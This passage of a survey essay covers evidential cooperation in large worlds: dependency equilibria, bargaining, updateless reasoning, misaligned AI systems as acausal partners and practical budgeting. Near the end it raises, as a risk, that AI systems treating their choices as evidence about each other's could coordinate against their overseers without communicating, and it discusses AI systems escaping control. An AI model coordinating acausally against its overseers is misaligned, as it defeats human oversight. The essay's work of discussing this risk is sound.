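E(*u*ᵢ | *a*) ≥ E(*u*ᵢ | *b*) for every alternative *b*

where E(*u*ᵢ | *a*) is what she should expect given that she does *a*.

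Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025), in *Elliptic curves in game theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players hold these beliefs about what they will do:

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| She defects | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If she cooperates, he cooperates with probability 3/4, so she expects 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/4, so she expects 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. Neither act is better for her, and the same is true for him, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Both expect more than the 1 they would get in the Nash equilibrium.

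Cooperation by both players with certainty is also an equilibrium, but defecting then has zero probability, so its expected payoff is undefined. Spohn therefore uses a limit in the definition. If both players defect together with some small probability and otherwise both cooperate, a player expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, however small that probability becomes. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in every prisoner's dilemma of this kind, infinitely many dependency equilibria are better for both players than the Nash equilibrium.

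Treutlein extends dependency equilibria to agents who are unsure of one another's values and can choose from a continuous range of acts. He proves that any outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every type of agent as the Nash equilibrium. He does this by constructing beliefs under which anyone who departs from the deal should expect the others to serve only their own values, so no one can expect to do better by departing.

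The theorem shows that the Nash bargaining solution is consistent with evidential reasoning. But so are Deals A, B and C, and so is having no deal, because a Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a narrower concept, in which a graph specifies which players' choices can depend on one another. That could help someone who knew the graph, but a cooperator doesn't know how her choice is related to a stranger's. Treutlein acknowledges that dependency equilibria don't narrow down what a cooperator should believe.

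### What happens without a deal

The Nash bargaining solution requires a *disagreement point*, which is what each agent gets if there is no deal. In ordinary bargaining, this is what happens when talks fail. ECL involves no talks, so cooperators have to guess the disagreement point as well. The natural guess is that everyone would serve their own values.

A ruthless bargainer might choose a worse fallback to get a better deal. In Treutlein's example, two players get 3 each if both pursue their own interests. With that outcome as the fallback, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 4 each. But the second player could threaten an act that would leave the first with −3 and himself with 2. With that threat as the fallback, the solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. The first player does worse than if neither had considered a deal, yet this outcome is also a dependency equilibrium.

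Treutlein thinks threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, because nobody issues any and it seems reasonable for rational agents to resist coercion. He considers the question open, though, because he uses ideas from bargaining to predict which deal strangers will find, and some of those ideas involve threats.

### When some cooperators would do better on their own

Even when a deal benefits everyone, some participants may do better with a smaller deal among themselves. In another of Treutlein's examples, two partners and an outsider each get a payoff of 3 without a deal. The partners can help each other and the outsider, but the outsider can do little for them.

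| | Each partner | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution for all three | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Deal between the partners only | 5 | 3 |

The outsider contributes least and gains most, so the partners would rather leave him out. A deal is *coalitionally stable* if no group could make all its members better off by leaving. The Nash bargaining solution isn't stable here, but the deal the partners would make without him is.

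Leaving a deal in ECL means adopting a narrower rule about whom to help. Agents who leave usually risk that others will then exclude them. This doesn't deter the partners, because their rule would leave out agents who contribute little, and they contribute a lot themselves.

Whether any stable deal exists depends on what the people left behind would do:

- If values are additive and those left behind may form any efficient compromise among themselves, but make no threats, Treutlein proves that at least one stable deal always exists. The leavers must assume whichever of these compromises is worst for them.
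- If those left behind would simply serve their own values, there may be none. In his example, two partners get 5 each without a deal and a third player gets 15, because what the partners do for themselves also benefits him. A deal for all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But the partners can get 8 each by pursuing a goal that only they share, which would leave the third player with 5. No deal can give the partners 8 each and the third player 15, so someone always has a reason to leave.

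Agents may know that a stable deal exists without being able to find it. To help them find one, Treutlein suggests changing the disagreement point to the most each agent could get alone if the others formed the efficient compromises that were worst for her. He says that this would guarantee stability, but it doesn't in his own example of the partners and the outsider. There the new disagreement point is 3 for each agent, the same as before, so the bargaining solution doesn't change and the partners would still leave. He lists how to choose a stable solution as an open problem.

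Gloor is less worried about smaller groups. Each additional value system brings more cooperators but also takes a share of everyone's attention, so a wider compromise isn't automatically better. He recommends cooperating mainly with value systems one already knows, expecting aliens to do the same with theirs.

### The cost of guessing differently

Treutlein leaves open how much cooperators lose if they settle on different deals. The loss depends partly on how quickly returns diminish. With square-root returns, two agents in mirror-image positions each get 1 without cooperating and 1.41 if both split their resources equally. If one gives away half but the other gives only 30 per cent, the more generous agent still gets 1.25 and the other gets 1.54, so their combined gain is nearly as large as before. The more generous agent does better than it would without cooperating as long as the other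 gives more than about 9 per cent. When returns don't diminish, a wrong guess can do much more harm, as it did for the strawberry lover who ended up with no cake.

Oesterheld doesn't think cooperators need a formal solution. Most people manage ordinary negotiations with an intuitive sense of fairness, and he expects similar intuitions to secure many of the gains from ECL. A formula would be of limited use anyway, since nobody can write down even their own values precisely. Intuition may be less reliable in ECL than in ordinary negotiations, though, because cooperators can't hear the other side object and correct a bad guess.

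Gloor accepts the basic approach but is more doubtful about people's ability to carry it out. He calls calculating exact equal-gains weights much too impractical for humans and recommends simple rules instead. His main worry is what he calls *superrationalizing*, in which a person thinks she is following an impartial rule but has chosen it because it suits her. Suppose most cooperators favour a project that benefits her own values, and she therefore supports it without looking into anyone else's priorities. People with rarer values have no such reason to be content with a crude rule, so she can't expect them to follow the one she thinks she is following. Gloor hopes that honest mistakes will at least not favour any particular value system, but he considers it legitimate to ask whether humans can get enough right to gain anything.

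A more basic difficulty is the regress familiar from acausal trade, in which each agent's choice depends on the other's. Treutlein thinks ECL doesn't escape it, because what an agent should infer about strangers may depend on how she has committed to respond to them. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, connected this problem with his scepticism that ECL has practical implications for humans, and thought that writing on ECL had given it too little emphasis. If he is right, much more could be lost than through an uneven split. An agent who can't tell what her choice indicates about anyone else's can't estimate her acausal influence, so she can't say whether any of these deals is worth joining.

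## Dealing with partners who know more or hold more, including AI systems

Guessing a fair deal is harder when the other side is in a very different position. Many of the resources beyond causal reach may belong to civilisations millions of years older than ours, or to AI systems that did not end up with the values their makers intended. These agents may have long since settled questions that still puzzle people here. The suffering reducer needs to know whether her choice is still evidence about theirs.

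### How knowledge reduces influence

Oesterheld imagines a devious postal worker who tells players in the donation game what others have chosen. A player who learns that 12 of the other 19 cooperated gets 24 dollars if she cooperates and 29 if she defects. Her choice can't be evidence about theirs, because she already knows what they chose, so she should defect even under EDT. As the postal worker informs more players, fewer have a reason to cooperate.

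Newcomb's problem has the same feature. As Isaacs and Levinstein note in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million dollars. If that box were transparent, an evidential reasoner would see what was in it and take both boxes. A good predictor would foresee this and leave it empty, so the reasoner does better if she can't see inside.

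Regions that can't affect each other can't exchange messages, but an old civilisation could still learn a great deal about how others choose by watching its neighbours. Suppose it starts out thinking that every possible rate of cooperation among careful deliberators is equally likely, and it treats its own choice as one more observation of that rate. If it has already watched *n* others choose, then cooperating rather than not cooperating raises its estimate of the chance that any given stranger cooperates by 1/(*n* + 3). That is 33 percentage points if it has seen no other choices, 1 point if it has seen 97, and about a hundredth of a point if it has seen 10,000.

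This loss needn't end cooperation, because the old civilisation's influence on agents who share its values has shrunk too, and in a large population only the ratio between the two influences matters. Cooperation suffers more if the knowledge is lopsided. If the old civilisation has watched thousands of art lovers choose but no suffering reducers, it may have almost no influence left on art lovers.

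*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions a related puzzle. Learning a lot about one's partner helps in ordinary acausal trade but may do harm in ECL. The paper tentatively suggests that two kinds of learning are involved. A trader wants to know how her partner would respond to each thing she might do, whereas the postal worker's victim learns what the others did, which doesn't help her cooperate.

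### Choosing a policy before the facts are in

The usual remedy is updateless reasoning, in which a player keeps to the policy that was best before the postal worker spoke. If the other players' policies were correlated strongly enough with hers, that policy was to cooperate whatever he said.

The standard test of this kind of reasoning is a thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, he gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, but you have to decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

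The objection to paying is that you know the coin landed tails, so the 100 dollars buys nothing. If you had promised to pay before the toss, you would have made a good bet and lost. But you may have made no such promise, and it is hard to see why a bet you could have made should bind you now. Under both EDT and CDT, keeping the money is the right choice if you care only about your own wealth.

The objection is weaker for someone with universe-wide values in a large world. Suppose you would use the money to reduce suffering. Other people with the same goal face the same offer, and for about half of them the coin lands heads. If you pay, that is evidence that they would have paid if their coins had landed tails, and so that their predictors give them 10,000 dollars. You care about the suffering they relieve as much as any you could relieve yourself, so EDT can recommend paying even though you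 know how your own coin landed.

That reply fails if the predictor uses a fact that is the same everywhere, such as whether a certain digit of pi is odd. Once you calculate the digit and find that you lost, you know that no one anywhere receives the 10,000 dollars. Only a fully updateless agent would still pay, and she would do so for the sake of an outcome that is mathematically impossible.

Knowing who holds power can raise the same problem. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden describes two agents who each have an even chance of gaining power and could both benefit from agreeing that the winner will help the loser. Suppose exactly one of them will control 100 units of resources, and value is the square root of the resources spent.

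| | Value expected beforehand | Value to the winner afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 5 | 10 |
| The winner splits the resources equally | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Both sides want the deal until they learn who won, and then the winner wants to leave it. In a large world, they can recover some of what they would lose. If art lovers hold power in some regions and suffering reducers in others, the winners in different regions can still trade with one another. But if AI systems turn out to escape their makers' control nearly everywhere, agents with the makers' values would have little power anywhere, and the AI systems would have lost most of their reason to serve those values. Only a policy adopted before the answer was known could have protected both sides.

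An evidential reasoner wouldn't necessarily choose to become fully updateless, though. In one of Finnveden's cases, Alice and Bob each send an agent to play for them, and each agent can pay 1 dollar to give the other side 10. Alice can send an agent that always defects or an updateless one. She thinks two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike, and that there is a 50% chance that Bob will send one. An updateless agent would therefore cooperate, expecting to gain 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 dollars. But Alice also believes that her choice of agent tells her nothing about what Bob or his agent will do. She therefore expects that sending an updateless agent would cost her a dollar without making Bob's agent any more likely to pay, so she sends the defector.

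Finnveden concludes that an agent who follows EDT would want her future self to help the agents she is correlated with at the time she commits, not those her future self is correlated with. Updateless reasoning can therefore preserve influence she still has, but she has no evidential reason to adopt it to regain influence she has already lost. An old civilisation that first thinks about cooperation after learning almost everything relevant may have little influence left to preserve.

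### Which evidence is worth having

Finnveden argues that cooperators should often spend resources to learn more about one another, provided they look for the right thing, although it might seem that they should avoid learning more. His arguments assume that nobody predicts or observes anyone else's action, so any correlation between actions comes from similar ways of deciding.

In a symmetrical case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Each has an acausal influence on the other of either 50 or 10 percentage points, with equal probability, and a cheap test would show which it is. Paying is worthwhile only if the influence is above a third. Paying without the test loses each of them 10 cents on average, while testing first and paying only if the influence is high gains each an average of 25 cents, minus the price of the test.

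The result is stranger when influence runs in a circle. Suppose Alice may influence Bob, Bob may influence Carol, and Carol may influence Alice. Each influence is equally likely to be complete or absent, independently of the others. Each person can pay 1 dollar to give someone else 3 dollars, and can pay 10 cents to learn about any one of the three influences. As Nguyen and Aldred's similar example suggested, Alice should help Carol, who may influence her. The table shows what Alice can expect if all three follow the same kind of policy.

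| Alice's policy | Paid to Carol | Received from Bob | Cost of evidence | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always help Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | none | $0.50 |
| Help Carol only if Alice influences Bob | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Help Carol only if Carol influences Alice | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

Alice does worst if she checks whether she influences Bob. When she does influence him, he follows the matching policy and checks whether he influences Carol, and half the time he doesn't. Alice does best if she checks whether Carol influences her, because Bob then checks whether Alice influences him and pays whenever she does.

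Finnveden calls the conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him. The conclusion seems to imply that an agent should never investigate whom she can influence, except as evidence about something else. When influence is mutual, as with Alice and Bob above, the two investigations are the same and the puzzle disappears.

Some evidence destroys influence automatically. If Alice estimates Carol's influence on her after taking her own decision into account, the estimate is always zero, because her decision is then fixed whatever Carol does. Other evidence only moves influence around. Let *x* be Carol's helping, *y* her refusing, *x*′ Alice's helping, and *e* a possible result of a test. If Carol's choice tells her nothing about the result, then

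Σ *p*(*e*) × [*p*(*x*′ | *x*, *e*) − *p*(*x*′ | *y*, *e*)] = *p*(*x*′ | *x*) − *p*(*x*′ | *y*)

The left side is Carol's average influence after the test and the right side is her influence before it. In the circle, her influence of 50 points becomes 100 or 0, which still averages 50. A civilisation can therefore study how strangers deliberate without expecting to lose the grounds for cooperation, as long as it avoids evidence from the decisions themselves. That may be hard, because watching agents decide is one of the main ways to learn how they deliberate.

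### Exchanges between unequal partners

Agents with very different resources can't copy each other's actions, but they may be able to follow the same general rule. Finnveden proposes one that doesn't refer to anyone's position. Each agent looks for a joint policy that assigns an action to every participant, shares the gains fairly, and leaves each participant better off, by her own estimate, than if she served only her own values. The agent then takes the action the policy assigns her.

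In one example, Alice can pay 1 dollar to give Bob 5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each thinks the other is 50 percentage points more likely to follow the rule for this exchange if they follow it themselves. If the rule has Alice pay and Bob send 2.33 dollars, each expects to gain about 17 cents by following it. Alice's expected gain is 0.5 × 2.33 − 1, and Bob's is 0.5 × 5 − 2.33.

Now suppose Bob is much better informed and thinks he has only 10 points of influence on Alice. He will send at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.50 dollars, while Alice needs more than 2 dollars to come out ahead, so they make no deal. This danger in dealing with a partner who knows more is less severe between large groups, because the test Finnveden applied to the paperclip and staple makers uses relative influence. If Bob's kind has 10 points of influence on Alice's kind and also 10 on one another, their knowledge has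 not made them worse trading partners.

A rich civilisation and a poor one can still find an exchange that benefits both, since the exchange can be as lopsided as their resources, but the poor one should expect to receive little. Finnveden compares evidential cooperation to a market in which people can buy only if they also have something to sell. An agent serves the values of those who care about what she does and can offer something to other cooperators, even if they have nothing to offer her.

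Cooperation between powerful parties can even harm weaker ones. In another of Finnveden's games, two players each have a button that takes 1 dollar from its owner and 1 from a bystander, and gives the other player 3. If both press, they gain 2 dollars each and the bystander loses 2. The bystander also has a button, which costs him 1 dollar and gives each player 1. If all three press, the total gain is 3 dollars, so the players can't keep 2 dollars each and also compensate the bystander fully. The bystander would prefer that nobody cooperated. Finnveden's rule requires a policy that benefits all three, but he expects the two players to ignore the bystander, since each has good evidence that the other will do the same. Finnveden presents this as a case where his rule gives the wrong answer.

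The two sides may also disagree about how common agents like each of them are. An agent who treats her own existence as evidence that agents like her are numerous will estimate their number to be higher than a stranger would. Finnveden thinks such disagreements could prevent a deal that would otherwise benefit both sides or, more rarely, make a deal possible.

### Whether misaligned AI systems are partners

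Finnveden calls an AI system *misaligned* if its values are very different from those its makers intended. An AI system that shares its makers' values, however strange, needs no separate treatment, because helping it is the same as helping its makers.

He thinks the case for cooperating with distant misaligned AI systems is weaker than the case for cooperating with evolved civilisations, because the AI systems probably think less like humans and face decisions less like ours. People here are deciding how to use a little influence over an uncertain future, while a distant AI system may already control whole galaxies and know far more about what other agents want.

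Neither reason is decisive. Nguyen and Aldred point out that acausal influence belongs to particular decisions, not to agents as a whole. A human and an AI system could differ in almost every way and still reason similarly when deciding whether to commit to cooperation. Finnveden considers someone who follows EDT and believes that many AI systems do too, but hardly any evolved agents. This person might have more influence on an average AI system than on an average evolved agent. But if the AI systems share these beliefs, they will doubt that they can influence evolved agents and so have little reason to help evolved agents' values. The two effects therefore tend to cancel out.

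He is undecided, and thinks he might conclude on reflection that AI systems are equally good partners. But including them changes little in his estimate of what ECL adds to the value of helping a random distant civilisation, because he doesn't expect misaligned AI systems to control many more civilisations than evolved values do. If the two groups are about the same size, and the case for cooperating with the AI systems is no stronger, including them can at most double the value. If a person's influence on them is a quarter as strong, they add roughly a quarter.

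The bound depends heavily on the guess about how many civilisations each group controls. If misaligned AI systems controlled ten civilisations for every one controlled by evolved values, they would add two and a half times as much as the evolved civilisations, even with only a quarter of the influence per civilisation. However much they own, AI systems count towards this total only if they care about distant places and take ECL seriously, and Finnveden doubts that they would do either by default.

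The universe may also contain powerful agents that fit neither category. Finnveden thinks we can ignore them if they rarely help or harm anyone in regions like ours. If most of the benefits of cooperation came through these agents, his estimate would leave out those benefits.

### The cosmic host

In work published in 2024, Nick Bostrom uses the term *cosmic host* for any agents whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be advanced civilisations, beings who run a simulation we live in, or the powerful beings that religions describe. He suggests that if they want others to follow certain norms, humans might have prudential and perhaps moral reasons to comply. He adds that superintelligent AI might be better than humans at discovering these norms, and that the host might want us to build such AI.

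A critic writing in 2026 objected that this depends on a series of assumptions, each resting on the ones before it:

1. Some form of rationality is a good guide to how superintelligences and aliens behave.
2. At least some advanced civilisations can coordinate on a vast scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the universe as a whole.
4. Some of those preferences give us reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

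The critic thinks the assumptions about motives and shared ways of thinking are poorly supported. Advanced civilisations might hide from one another, lie dormant until the universe cools, or take no interest in what happens elsewhere. If only a minority of them take part in the host, it has a weak claim to represent advanced life. The critic also distinguishes a norm, which persists because many parties expect one another to follow it, from a rule that a much stronger party can impose with almost no effort. Such a rule gives people only a prudential reason to obey.

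A civilisation that can never affect us can't punish or reward us, however powerful it is. Unless we live in its simulation, we have a prudential reason to respect its wishes only if our choices are correlated with those of agents who can serve our values. Cooperating on this basis is called evidential cooperation. It doesn't require a host with a single will, and it doesn't recommend deferring to dominant cooperators, because the values of weaker ones count too.

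### Evidence from language models

The only AI systems we can question about these matters are those on Earth. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, including games against similar agents. Some of the questions have agreed answers and test competence, while others, on which decision theorists disagree, test attitudes. Models at the time varied considerably in their attitudes, and the more competent ones tended to favour evidential decision theory (EDT).

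In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had four models play a repeated game in which players contribute to a common pool. How much each model cooperated differed significantly depending on whether they told it that it was playing against itself or against another AI agent. So the belief that the other players are copies can affect what a model does. But players in a repeated game can also react to one another's earlier moves, so it is hard to tell whether a model treated its choice as evidence about its copies' choices.

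In early tests in 2026, researchers asked models about Bostrom's cosmic host. Different model families took different positions, and the models kept returning to human interests even when given written principles meant to broaden their outlook.

These results are very weak evidence about distant AI systems. Language models learn from human writing, which includes the published arguments for EDT and for one-boxing, so a model that favours EDT may simply have absorbed the view from that writing. Models may also answer hypothetical questions differently from how they would act when much was at stake. The differences among models are slightly more informative, because they suggest that even systems trained on much the same text can decide differently. An AI system made by another species would have learned from other texts, under pressures nobody here can observe, so all the models on Earth together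 count as little more than a single observation for predicting its decisions.

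## Choosing what to do when the beneficiaries are unknown

Even if the suffering reducer accepts every step so far, she still knows almost nothing about what distant cooperators want. Oesterheld admits that nobody can currently work out whether ECL favours mass surveillance, abortion or the death penalty.

He thinks she can act anyway. Some actions help people who will know more later, so they are useful whatever the strangers want. Others rely on the little she does know. For example, extraterrestrials surely care less than humans about the Bible or the United States, and many probably care about satisfying the preferences of at least some other agents.

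### Putting more into widely shared concerns

Most people care about some things that many other agents value, such as justice, welfare and freedom, and some that few others do, such as their own comfort or their country's success. Oesterheld suggests shifting resources towards the widely shared concerns. Each cooperator does less for her private concerns, but she can expect a great many strangers to do more for the concerns they share with her.

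Forethought gives a test for whether it is worthwhile for a person to shift money from her private concern to a common one. She divides the number of correlated agents who share the common concern by the number who share her private one, weighting each agent by how strongly they correlate with her. If she values a dollar spent on her private concern a thousand times as much as a dollar spent on the common one, the shift is worthwhile only if this ratio is above a thousand. She can't do better by keeping her money and hoping that others pay, because her choice to keep it is evidence that they keep theirs. Even a dictator who controlled all the resources on Earth would have this reason to contribute.

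Oesterheld finds the argument persuasive but not conclusive. It assumes that a person's values are a simple weighted sum of shared and private concerns, but most people probably care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches a certain level. Anyone with only private concerns would lose from the shift. Finnveden accepts the basic argument but doubts it would change much for him, because he thinks learning how large the future could be has already made him about as unselfish as an abstract argument can.

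A widely shared concern may also be a bad one. Forethought's examples include a common wish to punish wrongdoers excessively. Forethought also warns that people with shared concerns may be easier to threaten as a group, using something they all dislike. This matters especially to the suffering reducer, who would bear more of the risk from threats and get less of the benefit.

Oesterheld is mainly a utilitarian, but he thinks ECL favours promoting moral pluralism, the view that many different things matter, over promoting utilitarianism alone. He would also encourage people to care about outsiders, since an alien has no special reason to prefer one country or species over another. In doing so, he would give up whatever he could have achieved by advocating his own view.

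### Spending less on contests over values

Suppose the suffering reducer's society cares about suffering as much as the average cooperator does. She could campaign to make it care more about suffering and less about nature or happiness. But if she does, she should expect nature lovers elsewhere to campaign for their societies to care more about nature and less about suffering, which would offset her success. Oesterheld therefore advises against such campaigns. He makes an exception for a society whose values are far from the cooperators' average, because moving it towards the average may benefit all the cooperators.

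Finnveden describes a supporter of faction A who can either fight faction B for influence or work on something both factions want, such as preventing a catastrophe. If she works on the shared goal, A loses some influence on her planet. But her choice is evidence that supporters of B do the same on planets where they could fight A, so A gains influence there. If her choice is only half as much evidence about B's supporters as about A's, A regains about half of what it loses, and her choice is worthwhile only if progress on the shared goal is worth at least as much to A as the remaining loss.

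He doubts that this matters much in practice. Competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, isn't mainly about universe-wide values. The argument applies better to someone who is devoted to spreading a particular moral theory, or who wants power in order to do good impartially.

People can also help end other people's conflicts. Suppose two groups on Earth are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their values are equally common among distant cooperators. Each group gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Oesterheld argues that a third party who practises ECL should encourage each group to cooperate, even if she cares about neither, because each decision to cooperate adds 1 to the combined payoff. If she belongs to one of the groups, she should cooperate in a single encounter even if the other side defects.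 In repeated dealings she should sometimes punish defection, because otherwise the other side would have no reason to stop.

Finnveden sees the clearest opportunity between people who focus on preventing suffering and people who focus on creating good futures. Both groups include people who have thought about ECL in similar ways, which makes a correlation between their choices more plausible. He recommends that they

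- take opportunities to help each other when a little effort would do a lot of good
- choose their work somewhat less by their values and somewhat more by what they are relatively good at
- avoid gains for their own side that cost the other side a lot.

He guesses that his choices are at least a tenth as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. If so, he should care at least a tenth as much about their values as about his own. At exactly a tenth, a suffering reducer should turn down a plan that advances her values by 1 unit if it sets theirs back by more than 10. She would give up some progress on reducing suffering here, and in return she could expect people elsewhere who focus on good futures to avoid plans that would greatly increase suffering.

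### Promoting reflection and leaving details to successors

Oesterheld thinks agents across the universe more often want decisions to rest on carefully considered values than on unconsidered ones. For example, he is unsure how much the suffering of insects matters, and more careful thought by others might help him. So he suggests promoting moral reflection, although it could turn a society against the values of the person promoting it.

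Oesterheld also recognises that support for reflection may be shallow. Many people favour open moral debate partly because they expect their own side to win, and they can't all be right. Someone who learned that her side would lose might stop wanting the debate. Debate can also polarise people instead of improving their views. He leaves open the empirical question of whether it would bring them closer to the cooperators' compromise.

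Most of the details can wait, because Finnveden expects people in the future to know much more about which values exist and to face immediate decisions about what to do with the resources of space. The task now is to build a healthy civilisation that is good at philosophy, so that they can decide well. They could still lose the chance to cooperate by making rash commitments to gain a bargaining advantage, or by learning too much too early, which can destroy acausal influence.

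Nguyen and Aldred also leave the details to the future, but they deny that this means doing nothing. A civilisation that genuinely tries to make its successors cooperate has evidence that similar civilisations are trying too. Some will fail, but they can still benefit from those that succeed. If a civilisation makes only a superficial attempt, it should expect the same from the others.

### Making AI systems cooperative

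The main practical recommendation in Nguyen and Aldred's introduction is that if people build advanced AI at all, they should make it cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not it shares their own values. Advanced AI may end up deciding how resources here are used, and thus how much strangers' values benefit. Its makers don't need to know what those values are, because an AI that looks for mutually beneficial arrangements is likely to help many of them. Making AI cooperative takes time and money that could go to the makers' own values, and the AI would later spend some of its resources on strangers.

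*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* gives three ways in which the opportunity could disappear:

- People build AI systems with unintended goals and lose control over what those systems do.
- The people who control advanced AI don't want it to consider ECL.
- An AI system has the right values but makes serious mistakes when it starts thinking about ECL, because its training didn't prepare it for the subject.

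The work is urgent only if future people and AI systems wouldn't reach the same conclusions anyway.

Oesterheld compares giving an AI system the cooperators' compromise values directly with making it reason well enough to work out a compromise itself. He sees several advantages in the second method. If ECL turns out to be mistaken, a system with those values built in would still promote strangers' values and get nothing in return. A system that reasoned its own way to cooperation could correct its makers' mistakes and stop cooperating if it found that there was nobody to cooperate with.

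Even then, designers would need to get the AI system's original values right. Suppose *m* equally powerful civilisations each build an AI system, and all the systems adopt the same compromise between their values. Each civilisation's values count for 1/*m* of the compromise, but *m* systems act on it, so each civilisation has as much total influence as it would if its own system served only its values.

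There is no agreed way to choose what to do when the beneficiaries are unknown. A reader commenting on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argued that people are unlikely to solve decision theory in time, so it would be better to make AI systems good at philosophy and let them work out whether to cooperate. One of its authors largely agreed and said they were not excited about existing ideas. Among other things, the author suggested testing how training affects which decision theories AI systems favour. For systems that escape control, the author proposed goals with diminishing returns, since an agent with such goals loses less by compromising.

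Finnveden's list of implications includes several of the actions above and adds others.

| Implication | Finnveden's judgement |
|---|---|
| Influence whether and how future people and AI systems practise ECL | Could be important |
| People focused on preventing suffering and people focused on good futures should care more about each other's values | The most important implication for how people treat other humans' values |
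| Make AI systems treat alien civilisations better | Plausibly 1.5 to 10 times as valuable as without ECL |
| Care less about which universe-wide values win | Seems minor in practice |
| Give slightly less priority to preventing human extinction from causes other than AI, because aliens may use some of the space | Minor: probably still at least half as valuable |
| Give slightly less priority to preventing an AI takeover, because distant AI systems may share the AI's values | Minor: probably still at least half as valuable |
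| Give more weight to suffering if more aliens care about it | Plausible, but the item he has thought about least |
| Build AI so that, if it ends up misaligned, distant misaligned AI systems would approve of its values | Very hard to tell good changes from bad ones |

He also considers the case where a person cares about alien values as much as her own. He guesses that if humans died out, only a third of the space they could have reached first would stay empty of aliens, and that there is a one in three chance that intelligence would not evolve again on Earth. Together, these guesses imply that about a tenth of the space would go unused, so preventing extinction would keep about a tenth of its value even on this extreme assumption.

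Nguyen and Aldred collected two rough estimates of the value of ECL. Paul Christiano guessed that answering the main questions about ECL would be 5 to 10 per cent as valuable as learning how to align AI, though he later thought some of the numbers he used were too low. Oesterheld estimated that acting on ECL is about as good for his values as multiplying his resources, and those of correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. Both estimates come from people sympathetic to the idea, and neither is based on a detailed calculation.

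Treutlein warns in a footnote that promoting ECL could also worsen other risks from advanced AI, citing Xu and Hubinger (2021). One possible danger is that AI systems that treat their choices as evidence about one another's could coordinate against their overseers without communicating. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that work on ECL might make AI alignment less likely to succeed. Finnveden suggests that it may be better to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and people are more competent.

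That suggestion conflicts with starting early. Encouraging AI systems to look for mutually beneficial arrangements is probably safer than teaching them a theory of cooperation with agents nobody can observe, and it is useful even if ECL is wrong.

### A budget with numbers

Suppose the suffering reducer runs a fund with 100,000 dollars, and each dollar relieves 1 unit of suffering. She could instead pay for work on cooperative AI that produces *v* units of value per dollar, spread evenly over the values of all correlated agents. As in Nguyen and Aldred's numerical model, 1 per cent of those agents share her values, and her choice is half as much evidence about what the others do as about what that 1 per cent do. The population is large, and the other agents face similar choices.

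The formula for helping a random civilisation then makes a unit of spread-out value worth 0.505 units to her. She should therefore spend everything on the shared project if *v*, the amount others gain for each unit she gives up, is above 1/0.505, or about 1.98, and everything on suffering if it is below that. Without ECL, only the 1 per cent that goes to her own values would count, and *v* would have to exceed 100 for her to choose the shared project.

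| Her influence on agents with other values, relative to those who share hers | Units the shared project must produce for each unit she gives up |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1 |
| A half | 1.98 |
| A tenth | 9.2 |
| A hundredth | 50 |
| None | 100 |

She may prefer to split the budget if the fund has diminishing returns. Suppose the suffering relieved grows with the square root of the amount spent, so that earlier dollars relieve more, and the last of the 100,000 dollars relieves 1 unit. Suppose also that the shared project produces 3 units per dollar. At a relative influence of a half, each dollar for the project is worth 3 × 0.505 = 1.515 units to her. She should give to the fund until another dollar would relieve less than that, at about 44,000 dollars, and give the other 56,000 to the project. The fund would then relieve about two thirds of the suffering it could have relieved with the whole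 budget. At a relative influence of a tenth, a dollar for the project is worth only 0.33 units to her, so she should give the project nothing.

The project could also backfire. If there is a chance *h* that it does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 2*h*. At a relative influence of a half, a 25 per cent chance of backfiring doubles the required ratio to about 4. A 45 per cent chance raises it to about 20, and at 50 per cent no ratio is high enough.

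### When she can't tell whether she is helping

She may have no good way to estimate *h*. Philosophers call this kind of problem *cluelessness*, and Nguyen and Aldred discuss two objections to ECL based on it. They say they aren't experts on the subject.

One objection is that a large world contains many strange things nobody here has thought of. A person's choices might acausally influence some of them, and the effects could be enormously good or bad. Nguyen and Aldred reply that this is equally true if she ignores ECL. If acausal influence is real and the world is large, someone who works to improve the lives of farm animals also makes choices that are evidence about what strange agents do.

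The other objection is a wager. If the world is large and acausal influence is real, she has no idea what to do, so she might as well act as if the world were small and had no such influence. Nguyen and Aldred aren't comfortable with this, and suspect that always assuming the situation in which one knows what to do would require many other uncomfortable wagers. Oesterheld uses the same form of argument to conclude that she should act as if the world is large, because her choices matter more if it is. She can't accept both arguments, so she needs a reason to prefer one.

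Their first reply shows that ECL isn't alone in having the problem, but that is little comfort if nobody who cares impartially about the universe can tell what to do. DiGiovanni has defended that conclusion in recent work on *unawareness*, the condition of not having thought of many of the outcomes that matter. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that it makes the usual method of calculating expected value unsuitable for impartial altruists. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises:

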